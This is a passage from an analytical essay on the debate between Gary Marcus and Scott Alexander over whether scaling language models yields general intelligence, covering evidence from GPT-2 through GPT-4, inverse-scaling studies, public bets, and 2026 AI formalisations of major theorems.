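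In his second reply, Marcus complained that Alexander had misrepresented him as saying that GPT's failures "prove" that purely statistical AI is a dead end. Marcus said he would never claim to have proved anything, and that he had called the failures "evidence (not proof)" that the field should seriously consider alternatives. Alexander's post now has "provide evidence" where Marcus quoted "prove", although Alexander's earlier post on Astral Codex Ten still describes Marcus as saying that GPT-2 had failed, "proving that something more is necessary". Marcus's 2020 essay supports his complaint, since he wrote there that Locke's hypothesis had failed "so far". His first reply supports it less well, because he compared the whole approach to a house on a rotten foundation.

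He also disliked being portrayed as a lone critic. He listed others with similar doubts, including Melanie Mitchell, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and even LeCun, his usual opponent, who agreed that scale alone was unlikely to be enough.

Steven Pinker doubted that it even made sense to ask whether scaling would lead to general intelligence. He debated this with Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was about to spend a year at OpenAI (Aaronson, 2022, *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*). Pinker treated whether people think as GPT-3 does and how to build better AI as separate questions. GPT-3 needed half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children speak quite well after three years, so he thought the human mind must work differently. He doubted that bigger models would stop blundering, but said that even if they did, they wouldn't be approaching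 general intelligence, because intelligence always means using information to reach particular goals in a particular environment. Aaronson admitted that he had no definition, but said almost anyone would call a machine superintelligent if it thought like Einstein a thousand times faster, so whether anyone could build one was a question for engineers. In July, Pinker compared "superintelligence" to "superpower", something people can imagine and would recognise but that corresponds to no single mechanism anyone could scale up (Aaronson, 2022, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*). Aaronson answered that the width of the birth canal and the supply of energy had constrained the human brain, so there was little reason to think it was near the limit of what is possible.

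A narrower hypothesis avoids Pinker's objection. Let "the method scales" mean that larger models of GPT-2's kind will eventually answer nearly all new questions like Marcus's correctly. Bayes' rule then gives the effect of a piece of evidence on the odds:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | the method scales) / P(evidence | it doesn't)

Suppose the probability that the method scales starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. Suppose also that a model as small as GPT-2 has a 95% chance of failing most of the prompts if the method scales and a 99% chance if it doesn't. The failures then multiply the odds by 0.95/0.99, or 0.96, which lowers the probability from 50% to 49%. Nine failures probably share a cause, so it would be a mistake to treat them as nine separate pieces of evidence, which would lower the probability to 41%.

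Suppose GPT-3 does much better on new questions of the same kinds, and that this improvement was 90% likely if the method scales and 50% likely if it doesn't. The odds that the method scales rise by a factor of 1.8, and the probability goes from 49% to 63%, a change of 14 points, compared with one point from the failures.

The numbers are invented, but they help locate the disagreement. Someone who thinks GPT-2 had every advantage would expect a working method to have shown more by 2019. They might give the failures only a 50% probability if the method scales, and so lower their estimate that it scales from 50% to 34%. Alexander's comparison with the brain is in effect an argument for raising that first probability to 95%. What people said in 2019 supports that figure better than the comparison does. OpenAI had called GPT-2 far from usable, and Alexander had written that AI systems didn't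 have reason yet, so people who expected the method to improve were already expecting such failures.

Marcus's reply would also weaken the evidence from GPT-3. If more data would improve any pattern matcher, the improvement was likely even if the method had a low ceiling. If we raise the probability of improvement under a low ceiling from 50% to 85%, GPT-3 moves the estimate only from 49% to about 50%. This is a reasonable defence, but Marcus offered it after the improvement. In 2020 he had written that the problems were much the same as nearly 25 years earlier, which doesn't suggest that he expected the next model to do much better.

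### Failures that would count for more

Marcus's inference would be much stronger if some type of failure stayed just as common in larger models. Suppose a tester wrote new questions about the locations of objects for each model, and models with 1 billion, 100 billion and 10 trillion parameters all got about 20% right. If that result had a 5% chance under a method that scales and a 40% chance under one that doesn't, it would lower the estimated probability that the method scales from 50% to 11%.

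In June 2022 Marcus thought he had evidence of this kind in BIG-bench, a large, newly published collection of tests by 442 authors. Larger models did better on many of the tests but not all, and the paper concluded that some problems would need new approaches as well as scale. Marcus called the tests on which larger models did no better "the wall".

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest that found 11 tasks on which larger models do worse. One, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds when the outcome points the other way. For example, someone takes a bet with a 90% chance of losing 100 dollars and a 10% chance of winning five, and happens to win. The right answer is that taking the bet was a mistake. But in all the worked examples in the prompt, good bets win and bad bets lose, so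 a model can learn to look only at the result. Small models guessed at random, and larger ones did worse than chance.

This failure seemed to worsen with scale until researchers tested a larger model. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the 11 tasks on a model with 540 billion parameters and about five times the training computation of any model in the contest. Performance still fell steadily with size on only four tasks. It rose steadily on one, and on the other six, including the bets, it fell up to a certain size and then rose. Adding a single worked example to the prompt was enough to stop the steady decline on the four tasks.

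Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier, misleading task. A small model can do neither, a medium-sized model does the misleading task well, and a large model can ignore it. They also warn that many of these tasks remained unsolved, and that the largest model often did no better than the smallest. Their results are a reason to put the chance of seeing a flat or falling trend above 5% even if the method scales, unless the trend covers a very wide range of model sizes.

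Some failures of this kind still occur. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 of 1,485 test problems on which models with up to 10 billion parameters beat models with 70 billion or more, averaging 66% against 42%. But choosing problems because the small models did better on them exaggerates the gap, so new problems of the same kinds would be a fairer test.

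*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) compares pairs of models that handle both pictures and text. In a minority of comparisons, the smaller model won, often on spatial reasoning questions that involved several images. When the models reasoned step by step, the larger model recovered 43.5% of the questions it had lost, but the smaller one kept a clear lead in about a quarter of 375 cases. Spatial reasoning is among the tasks Marcus said would be hard for these systems. But each case compares only two models, which can't show whether the trend would reverse at a larger size, as it did for the bets.

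A failure would also be stronger evidence if Marcus's theory predicted it and the scaling hypothesis didn't. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) show what such a prediction might look like. They reasoned that a program trained to predict web text should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood ought to make no difference, and they tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely string of words, and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is how to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it got the answer wrong when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, which has no everyday use.

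These results fit Marcus's argument in *The Algebraic Mind*. A system that represents "multiply by a and add b" as a rule with variables should find both sums about equally easy. But McCoy and colleagues derived their prediction from the training task, without assuming that networks need built-in symbols. A supporter of scaling can also accept the prediction, since a program may do worse on rare tasks than on common ones while improving at both.

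A year later, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated the work with o1, which OpenAI had optimised for reasoning. o1 did far better than earlier models on rare versions of common tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word, but it still did better when the answer was likely text. Because OpenAI had trained o1 differently from those models, Marcus could credit its gains to a change of method rather than to size.

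## What happened when larger models met the same questions?

GPT-3 was a cleaner test of scaling than o1, because OpenAI had changed little except the size. In Slate Star Codex's *The Obligatory GPT-3 Post* (2020), Alexander called GPT-3 "just much bigger", with 175 billion parameters compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion. One of its most surprising gains was in arithmetic, which nobody had set out to teach it.

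### Three plus five

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Bender and Koller argued that a program trained only on text can't learn what the text is about. Arithmetic was one of their examples, because doing a sum requires connecting words to numbers. They gave GPT-2 the prompt "Three plus five equals", printed five of its continuations, and wrote that the problem was "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any language model trained only on text.

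Alexander, by contrast, expected stronger programs to pick up new abilities without being taught, as GPT-2 had when he got it to count to five. Addition is an obvious next step after counting.

OpenAI published results that bear on both views in the same year. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown and colleagues asked GPT-3 to add random numbers of different lengths, sometimes with no examples and sometimes with up to 50 worked examples in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of sums it got right. For comparison, the last column gives the calculated score of an imaginary program that knows every single-digit sum, adds column by column, and never carries a one.

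| Length of numbers | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, with examples | Never carrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits | 76.9 | 100.0 | 55.0 |
| Three digits | 34.2 | 80.4 | 30.3 |
| Four digits | 4.0 | 25.5 | 16.6 |
| Five digits | 0.7 | 9.3 | 9.2 |

Bender and Koller's claim about arithmetic was wrong. They could still say that GPT-3 produced correct answers without knowing what a number is, but they had said that language models could not solve the problem.

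The results by size also weaken any judgment of the method based on GPT-2. Brown and colleagues trained eight versions of GPT-3. The six smallest, with up to 6.7 billion parameters, each got fewer than 20% of two-digit sums right, even when given examples. The version with 13 billion got more than half right, and the largest got them all right. Two of the six smallest were larger than GPT-2, so its failure at sums was very weak evidence of what a much larger model would do.

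To check whether GPT-3 could have memorised the answers, Brown and colleagues searched its training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17. They searched for "plus" and "+", so they would have missed sums written without either, such as a list of calories with a total. But there are a million ways to pair two numbers below 1,000, and a model that gets 80% of them right can't have seen most of them in training.

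Brown and colleagues also noticed that GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one, and took this as a sign that it was attempting the calculation. Some readers objected that a program reciting memorised single-digit sums would make the same mistake. The last column of the table shows how often a program that never carries would be right. Two random digits add up to nine or less 55% of the time, so it would get 55% of two-digit sums right, 0.55² or about 30% of three-digit sums, and so on. With examples, GPT-3 did far better than that on two and three digits, so it must usually have carried correctly. On five digits it did no better. The match may be a coincidence, because GPT-3 could have got some sums with carries right and some easy ones wrong, but it hadn't learned a method that worked for numbers of any length.

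Marcus could fairly say that a child who understands how to add three-digit numbers can add five-digit ones, given paper and patience. But GPT-3 had a handicap that the child doesn't. Nostalgebraist's *bpe blues +* lists how GPT-2 splits every number up to 9999 into tokens, and GPT-3 seems to have kept the same system. All one- and two-digit numbers are single tokens. Just over half of three-digit numbers and almost all four-digit numbers are split into two tokens, in unpredictable places. The number 2500 is one token, but 3500 is split into "35" and "00", and 4500 into "4" and "500". The model isn't given the digits inside a token, so it has to learn separately what each token is worth. Nostalgebraist thought this made arithmetic look much harder, but had once thought the same about words, which GPT-2 handled well.

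Separating the digits is an obvious way to check whether the tokens caused the errors. *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, from MIT CSAIL, describes putting a separator between the digits in both the worked examples and the question. GPT-3 then failed at sums it could do in the usual format, and it didn't benefit from examples that showed the working digit by digit. This is good evidence that GPT-3's skill depended on a familiar layout. It doesn't rule out that the tokens also caused errors, because the new layout was unfamiliar as well as clearer.

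GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could use written working. A post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, *ChatGPT (4) can do 3-digit multiplication* (2023), uses a method that splits each number by place value. For example, 23 × 45 becomes (20 + 3) × (40 + 5), which expands to 800 + 120 + 100 + 15, or 1,035. The Slate Star Codex reader daneelssoul had thought such programs could never do this.

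### Common numbers and rare ones

The best evidence for Marcus's view of arithmetic came from smaller models. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested whether a model does better on sums whose numbers are common in its training text. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training text, so the researchers used three similar models from EleutherAI, a research group that had published its models and their training text. The largest, GPT-J, has 6 billion parameters.

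The researchers counted how often each number appeared in the 800 gigabytes of text. Then they subtracted the model's accuracy on the rarest tenth of the numbers from its accuracy on the most common tenth. The table shows GPT-J's overall accuracy and this gap, in percentage points. In the rows marked "#", they replaced the words "plus" and "times" with that symbol, so the model had to infer the operation from the examples.

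| Task | Accuracy, 2 examples | Gap | Accuracy, 16 examples | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 88.2 | 16.8 | 88.6 | 16.4 |
| Multiplication | 35.9 | 77.6 | 40.9 | 73.3 |
| Addition with # | 7.8 | 18.1 | 26.2 | 38.5 |
| Multiplication with # | 3.1 | 14.1 | 11.0 | 39.6 |

Given two examples, GPT-J must have got at least 77.6% of multiplications right for the most common numbers and at most 22.4% for the rarest. Even the rare numbers appeared millions of times in the training data, so the model had many chances to learn them. Like GPT-4's trouble with unusual versions of the Celsius conversion, this result favors Marcus's view, because it looks much more like a large collection of partly learned facts than a rule with variables.

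Common numbers may also be easier to multiply by, as 10 and 20 are. This probably explains some of the gap, but it's less convincing for 24 and 23, where Razeghi and colleagues found a difference of more than 20 points.

They also found a task where the gap nearly vanished. After eight examples, GPT-J converted decades to years almost perfectly, whether the number was common or not, since the task only required putting a zero on the end. So the model could learn a rule that applied to nearly any number, at least when the rule was very simple. Its dependence on common numbers on other tasks therefore can't show that networks of this type never learn rules.

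GPT-J's scores also suggest that size isn't the only factor. It got 88% of its additions right, while the version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, which is about the same size, got fewer than 20%. The tests weren't identical, since the second number in GPT-J's additions was never above 50, but the difference is still large. Training text probably contributed to it, since GPT-J's included the mathematics problems that Saxton and colleagues had written at DeepMind. This gives some support to LeCun's view that a network needs suitable training more than a new design.

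GPT-J got only 1.6% of additions right with no examples in its prompt, but 88.2% with two. Two examples can hardly have taught it to add, so they presumably showed it what sort of answer to give. Bender and Koller's prompt to GPT-2 had no examples either, so it was a poor test of what even GPT-2 could do.

### The nine prompts

Marcus's own prompts had to wait until June 2022, when Alexander typed nine of them, word for word, into an advanced version of GPT-3. He gave each answer a tick, a cross or a doubtful face on Astral Codex Ten:

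- **Ticks.** Three trophies, four cookies, Greek for Mykonos, German for Hamburg, and probable death for the drinker of hydrochloric acid.
- **Doubtful.** Spanish for Trenton, and a foot that will "tend to bleed" after an anvil lands on it.
- **Crosses.** The keys, now in the narrator's purse, and the broken bottle, which had lost all its water but still held a third of a litre.

He counted five to seven answers as right, depending on how strict he was. The strict count includes an answer in which someone who grew up in Hamburg is fluent in German "but I am not a native speaker", which is odd. Marking that answer wrong would lower the count to four.

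Alexander thought that GPT-3's wrong answers were mostly the fault of the prompts, so he reworded two of them to ask plainly for a fact. When he wrote that somebody grew up in Trenton and ended the prompt with "their first language is most likely", GPT-3 answered English. He then asked where keys left in a bar would be the next morning, and GPT-3 answered that they would be gone. When he tried again and asked simply where the keys were, it answered that they were on the table in the bar. This last answer shows that GPT-3 could keep track of the keys when the question was clear, though Alexander had kept rewording the question until he got a correct answer.

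He also worried that OpenAI might have added correct answers to Marcus's prompts by hand. To check, he tried a similar example alongside each prompt, and concluded that OpenAI hadn't. This is the right kind of control, but he didn't print the examples or the answers, so readers can't tell how similar the examples were to Marcus's prompts.

As Davis pointed out, retesting only the prompts an older model failed favours the newer one, but luck is unlikely to explain this much improvement. GPT-2 had scored about 20% on Marcus's pilot benchmark, and a program with a 20% chance of getting each prompt right would get five or more out of nine right only about 2% of the time.

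The cause of the improvement is harder to identify. The version of GPT-3 that Alexander used was larger than GPT-2, but OpenAI had also trained it to follow instructions, using examples of good responses. Such training might well help a model treat a prompt as a question instead of the opening of a story. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Alexander quotes Marcus as saying only that InstructGPT, OpenAI's name for the versions with this training, was "maybe" better than GPT-3.

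### Eighty prompts and a stricter mark

Alexander reran six of the GPT-3 failures that Davis and Marcus had published, and gave the newer GPT-3 four and a half out of six. He gave half credit for a lawyer who wears a bathing suit to court but prepares an apology. Davis and Marcus had published GPT-3's successes in 2020 as well as its failures, so they could make a fairer comparison. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) later reran 80 prompts on a version that was by then open to the public.

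| | Tests | Success | Failure | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 157 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 2022 | 80 | 50% | 40% | 10% |

They called this a slight improvement. With so few prompts, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points either way, so the figures are also consistent with a substantial improvement or none. Some answers got worse. In 2020 GPT-3 correctly completed Marcus's prompt about the frogs with "seven", but in 2022 the newer version answered 5.

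Their marking was strict. When a diner had no spoon for a bowl of soup, GPT-3 suggested asking the waiter for one, or failing that for a fork or a straw. They marked this as a failure, noting that it was "fine except for the suggestion that you ask for a fork". Other failures were harder to dispute. In one, a meeting began at 3:30 and lasted over an hour, but the narrator still caught the 4:30 train.

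Davis and Marcus also wrote that the 2022 version was much less likely to give ridiculous answers or wander off the subject, and that its mistakes were subtler. Their marking couldn't show this, because it counted an answer about a genie in a tower and an answer about a fork as one failure each. Alexander's looser marking could show it, but relied more on his judgement. He said that when GPT-3 got an answer "wrong", he tended to agree with GPT-3 more than with Marcus.

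Both sides graded their own reruns, and both had a position to defend. Alexander was explaining why he had just bet a reader that image generators would soon overcome similar failings, and Davis and Marcus had written a critical article. A better test would have mixed the answers from old and new models and had them graded by someone who didn't know which were which.

### GPT-4 and the published prompts

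Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, a LessWrong contributor gave it all fifteen prompts from Alexander's post, of which nine came from the GPT-2 essay and six from the GPT-3 article. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that it got every one right. The contributor had first told GPT-4 to complete the prompts in 50 words or less and said that short answers were better. Marcus had given GPT-2 no such instruction, and GPT-2 would probably have treated one as more text to continue.

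By then some of the prompts had been on the web for over three years, and several readers thought GPT-4 might have learned the answers. One strongly suspected that OpenAI had deliberately trained it on them. Another pointed out that the critics' articles mostly printed the wrong answers, so a program that only copied what it had read would be more likely to repeat that the drinker of cranberry and grape juice is "now dead". Working out from the mockery that this answer was silly would itself take some understanding. This is a good argument, but it doesn't cover every prompt, since Marcus and Davis had sometimes explained the right answer. They had said, for example, that a table too wide for a doorway should go through on its side or without its legs.

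New questions are a better check. One reader reworded a couple of the prompts and found that GPT-4 did just as well, which is reassuring, though the sample is very small. xcorr's *Does GPT-4 have common sense?* (2023) asked about soup again, this time with a packed lunch and only a fork. GPT-4 sensibly suggested borrowing a spoon or drinking from the bowl. It also suggested scooping up the soup with the fork, or wrapping foil around the prongs to make a spoon. The blogger gave it two out of four, but a reader replied that the last two ideas weren't ridiculous if nothing else was available.

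The same blogger ran a larger test with 1,000 sets of three objects. The model had to pick the odd one out, and its answer counted as correct if it matched the choice most people had made. GPT-4 matched it 63% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, and always knowing the popular choice would give about 92%. GPT-3.5, its predecessor, had reached 55%, but only when the blogger asked each question in three different orders and took a majority vote. Given an anchor, a banana peel and a recorder, GPT-4 chose the anchor because it was heavy, while most people chose the banana peel. So there was a real improvement on questions that no critic had published, but it was much smaller than one would expect from a score of fifteen out of fifteen.

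In *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, Arkoudas (2023) tested GPT-4 on 21 new reasoning problems and concluded that it could not reason, though he called the improvement over GPT-3.5 "genuinely impressive". His results show that GPT-4 could get a perfect score on Marcus's questions and still make many mistakes on other problems. They don't show whether it had memorised Marcus's questions, because his problems were not variants of them.

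The LessWrong discussion also shows that people can miss a model's mistakes when marking its answers. Marcus had complained that GPT-4 couldn't understand the word "third". A reader replied by posting a conversation in which it seemed to understand the word quite well. But when he asked for the third letter of the third word of "What is the third letter of the third word of this sentence", GPT-4 said that the third word was "third", when it is "the". The reader admitted that he hadn't noticed the mistake until somebody else pointed it out.

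Marcus's stronger complaint was that OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size, design or training text, so "we don't know what explains its success". This weakens the rerun as evidence for scaling in particular. It matters much less for Alexander's broader prediction that such mistakes would disappear within a model or two, because GPT-4 no longer made them, whatever the reason.

### The story by 2025

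In February 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd presented these reruns as a pattern in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*. In his account, GPT-3 solved most of the problems GPT-2 had failed, Marcus wrote a new list of 15 that GPT-3 failed, and GPT-4 solved most of those. Todd's outline is right except for the count. The 15 prompts in the GPT-4 rerun combined both of Alexander's sets, and the newer GPT-3 had already answered at least nine of them correctly by Alexander's marking.

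Todd's own test used different questions. Marcus had just asked ChatGPT for a table of the American states with their population, area and median income, and it had left some states out. Todd noticed that Marcus had used the free version, which ran on GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. He gave the same request to o1, which listed all 50 states. It also added population densities and counted the vowels in the states' names, although Marcus's vowel question had been about Canadian provinces.

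Todd checked only whether the mistakes Marcus had found recurred, and he said that some of the figures were probably wrong. His test shows that Marcus was judging the field by an outdated model. It is weaker evidence about the effect of size, because OpenAI had also trained o1 to check its work, using a great deal of extra reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward.

In a later discussion on Astral Codex Ten, a reader went back to the original essay and told a commenter, apparently Marcus, that "all of these examples are handled perfectly well" now. The reader's first example was the town of Springfield, where everybody loves Susan. The reader gave no scored rerun, but the claim is easy to believe. It would be hard to learn much from a rerun today, because the examples about Susan, the trophies and the keys have been public for years and may be in any current model's training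 data.

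## What would each side have accepted as decisive?

A test written in advance can settle more than a rerun of published prompts, if both sides accept it. Alexander's 2019 post contained no such test. The closest thing was an imaginary program with near-infinite data and computing power that proves P != NP, and nobody can build that. But his argument implied that larger models of GPT-2's kind would acquire abilities that smaller ones lacked. If a series of much larger models had shown no new abilities, that would have counted heavily against him, but he didn't say how much larger the models had to be or how many it would take.

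Marcus came a little closer to naming a decisive result in 2020. He wrote in The Gradient that if a system like GPT-2, with no built-in sentence trees, really could converse and reason, it would be "a powerful indictment of linguistics". He complained that current systems couldn't follow who did what to whom in a story, or where, when and why. So a system with little built in would have counted against his view if it tracked events, places and causes reliably, though he didn't say how reliable it had to be.

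### The bet on GPT-4

In June 2022 Marcus offered to bet Alexander that he and Davis would find many failures in GPT-4's physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day if OpenAI gave them unrestricted access. The bet assumed that GPT-4 would have basically the same architecture as GPT-3, with more data. Marcus added that he could retire if language models on their own ever stopped being weak at understanding the physical and psychological world.

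Alexander declined Marcus's offer on Astral Codex Ten because he agreed that Marcus and Davis would find many problems. Marcus then called the offer a "sucker bet" and said Alexander had been wise to refuse. Marcus would very probably have won, and Communications of the ACM lists an article of his called "GPT-4's Successes, and GPT-4's Failures". But both men expected that outcome, so it couldn't have changed either one's mind. A bet on how often GPT-4 failed would have been more useful. Marcus and Davis could have written 100 questions before the model's release, and each side could have predicted the score.

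Alexander had a bet about image generators with a reader called Vitor. He claimed to have won in "I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months", a post listed in Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Gary Marcus*, and again in 2025 in "Now I Really Won That AI Bet". According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, Marcus called the second post a "straw man" that didn't fully engage with the case against the existing approach to AI. His objection was reasonable, since he had never denied that developers would fix particular flaws.

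### Five probabilities

Instead of the GPT-4 bet, Alexander published five predictions, each with a probability. The table gives their terms and Marcus's answers. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.

| Prediction | Alexander | Marcus | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, someone produces a language model based on deep learning that Marcus admits is significantly better than the best of June 2022 | 97% | Agreed | No |
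| Before 2030, such a model makes "few or no embarrassing errors" on practical reasoning; it might, for example, beat a ten-year-old | 66% | Too vague | Perhaps, with an agreed test |
| The first system that most people accept as AGI descends in some important way from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | Too vague | Hardly |
| It does so without a paradigm shift centred on people deliberately adding neurosymbolic systems of Marcus's kind (other shifts are allowed) | 66% | About 20% | Yes |
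| It does so with no further paradigm shift at all, beyond the minimum needed to handle more than short texts, such as sensors or a larger attention window | 40% | About 10% | Yes |

Marcus objected that "deep learning based" could describe a hybrid in which deep learning was one of a dozen mechanisms. He had a similar objection to "descendant". If the first AGI were half language model and half something like CYC, a large collection of hand-written facts and rules, both camps could claim it as a descendant of their work.

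Marcus accepted the two predictions about paradigm shifts. He put the chance that AI needs some shift at 90%, against the 60% implied by Alexander's figures, and the chance that it needs symbols at 80%, which he compared with 34% for Alexander. The 34% is too high because it includes Alexander's 10% for an AGI that doesn't descend from deep learning. Marcus had subtracted Alexander's 66% from 100%, but the 66% covered only systems that both descend from deep learning and lack the neurosymbolic shift. Alexander's figures come to 40% for no shift, 24% for a neurosymbolic shift, 26% for some other shift and 10% for an AGI that doesn't descend from deep learning. Marcus's figures imply roughly 10% for no shift, 80% for symbols and 10% for some other shift.

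These gaps are wide enough for a bet. Alexander could have risked $25 to win $75 on the prediction of no further shift. With his probability of 40%, he would expect to gain 0.4 × 75 − 0.6 × 25, or $15. With Marcus's probability of 10%, Marcus would expect to gain 0.9 × 25 − 0.1 × 75, also $15. But neither post names a stake or a judge, and the three predictions about AGI have no deadline.

They also needed a definition of a paradigm shift. Marcus proposed to count any departure from just scaling up the existing kinds of network, such as making a language model one part of a larger system that stores statements in a symbolic memory. A reader immediately asked whether a Transformer with an external memory, which researchers had already built, was a paradigm shift. Alexander could call it a larger attention window, which his wording allowed, and Marcus could call it the start of the shift he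 had predicted.

In the same post, Marcus also responded to Aaronson, who had asked him to name tasks that GPT-10 would still do badly if nobody added any new ideas. Marcus promised to post a YouTube video admitting he was wrong if a GPT-10 that was just a bigger GPT-3 could read whole novels, watch whole films, answer subtle questions about the characters and say when to laugh.

Neither man named a result that would more clearly refute his view. This one is weak because it requires that nothing change except size. A company has no reason to hold everything else fixed for seven generations, so Marcus might never have to make the video, however good the systems become.

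### Five tasks for Elon Musk

About a week before the exchange with Alexander, Marcus had already written down a test of general intelligence. Elon Musk had said that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. In reply, Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet $100,000 against it. He defined AGI as intelligence that is flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a person's, and predicted that in 2029 AI would not be able to:

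- watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, or by talking to a non-expert, without gluing together existing libraries
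- take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature and convert them into a form suitable for symbolic verification

Marcus would lose if AI managed at least three of the tasks. In June 2024 he added that a single system had to do all three. Musk hadn't replied after a week, but others had matched the stake. In June 2022 Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) repeated the challenge for the larger sum in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. Marcus challenged Musk again in 2024 with *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, which set a deadline of the end of 2025.

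The five tasks have a date and a pass mark, which makes them much firmer criteria than anything in the 2020 essay. But they measure only what AI can do, not how it works, so if a neurosymbolic system passed all five, Marcus would lose the bet even though he had been right about the method.

### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus found a taker for a later list. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, announced a bet on ten tasks. Miles Brundage is an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. He wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027. They agreed that this would be strong evidence of generality, and grouped the tasks by difficulty:

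- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it.
- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write the 10,000 lines of bug-free code.
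- **The most accomplished people:** write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; convert arbitrary proofs. The first three must involve little or no human help.

They left out the kitchen task because they didn't want the bet to depend on progress in robotics. A panel of judges accepted by both men will have broad discretion to decide the outcome. The AI may be tailored somewhat to each task, but it can't be ten completely separate systems. Each task should be feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work.

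Whoever wins the bet, Brundage gives $20,000 to charity and Marcus gives $2,000, and the winner chooses where both sums go. If Brundage would otherwise have given $20,000 to a charity he liked, the bet improves on that only if his chance of winning is above 20,000/22,000, or 91%. Forecasters thought his chance was much lower. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put Marcus's chance at 83%. The same site gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of Marcus's five earlier tasks before 2030, and 99% for the task about understanding a novel.

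The forecasts are consistent because the newer list is much harder. Ordinary adults or experts can do six of its ten tasks, and the other four are at the limit of human ability. An AI that could do all six would still have to do two of the other four for Brundage to win.

Alexander thought Brundage had agreed to terms that were too favorable to Marcus. In a links post reproduced in the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Miles Brundage*, he said Marcus's public statements made modern AI sound like mostly hype, yet the bet was about Nobel-quality discoveries. He worried that AI might make such a discovery in 2026 but fall just short of writing a Pulitzer-quality book, and that Marcus would then claim victory over the optimists. The complaint is fair, because Marcus can win this bet even if AI does far more than his 2020 essay would lead anyone to expect.

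### Fermat and the enormous theorem

The task on which AI has made the clearest progress is converting proofs, or formalisation. Mathematicians usually do it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A textbook might say that the sum of two even numbers is obviously even. In Lean, somebody has to define "even" (a number is even if it equals 2k for some whole number k), write the two numbers as 2m and 2n, and justify

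2m + 2n = 2(m + n)

by a rule of arithmetic that Lean already has. A research paper skips thousands of such steps, and may use objects that nobody has yet defined in Lean.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages and relied on a large body of earlier work. On 4 September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced that Claude had produced the first complete computer-checked proof. Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

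Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had £1 million and five years for his own Fermat project, and had promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s. He compiled Anthropic's 13.4 million lines of Lean and ran a separate checking program. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he reports that the proof is correct. Claude followed a 1995 exposition, and its proof covers prime exponents from 17 upwards. Earlier work had formalised the smaller odd primes. Buzzard says mathematicians learn essentially nothing from the result about Fermat's theorem, which they already believed, but a great deal about what AI can now formalise.

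Wallstreetcn's *姚班校友主导，Claude攻克费马大定理首个完整形式化证明*, a report from a Chinese financial news site, describes how dozens of copies of Claude worked in parallel and at first lost track of the project. The researchers then moved them to a platform called Prove2Me, which maps the theorems and shows which are proved and which still need earlier results. The model was general-purpose, and people gave it only limited mathematical guidance, which fits Brundage's rule against systems built for a single task. It is harder to tell whether the project stayed within $1 million. It used about 6 billion output tokens, so the average cost, including the text the model had to read, would have to be below about $167 per million output tokens.

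The second project was much longer. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the pieces from which all finite groups are built, and their classification is a complete list of them. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (26 October 2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean.

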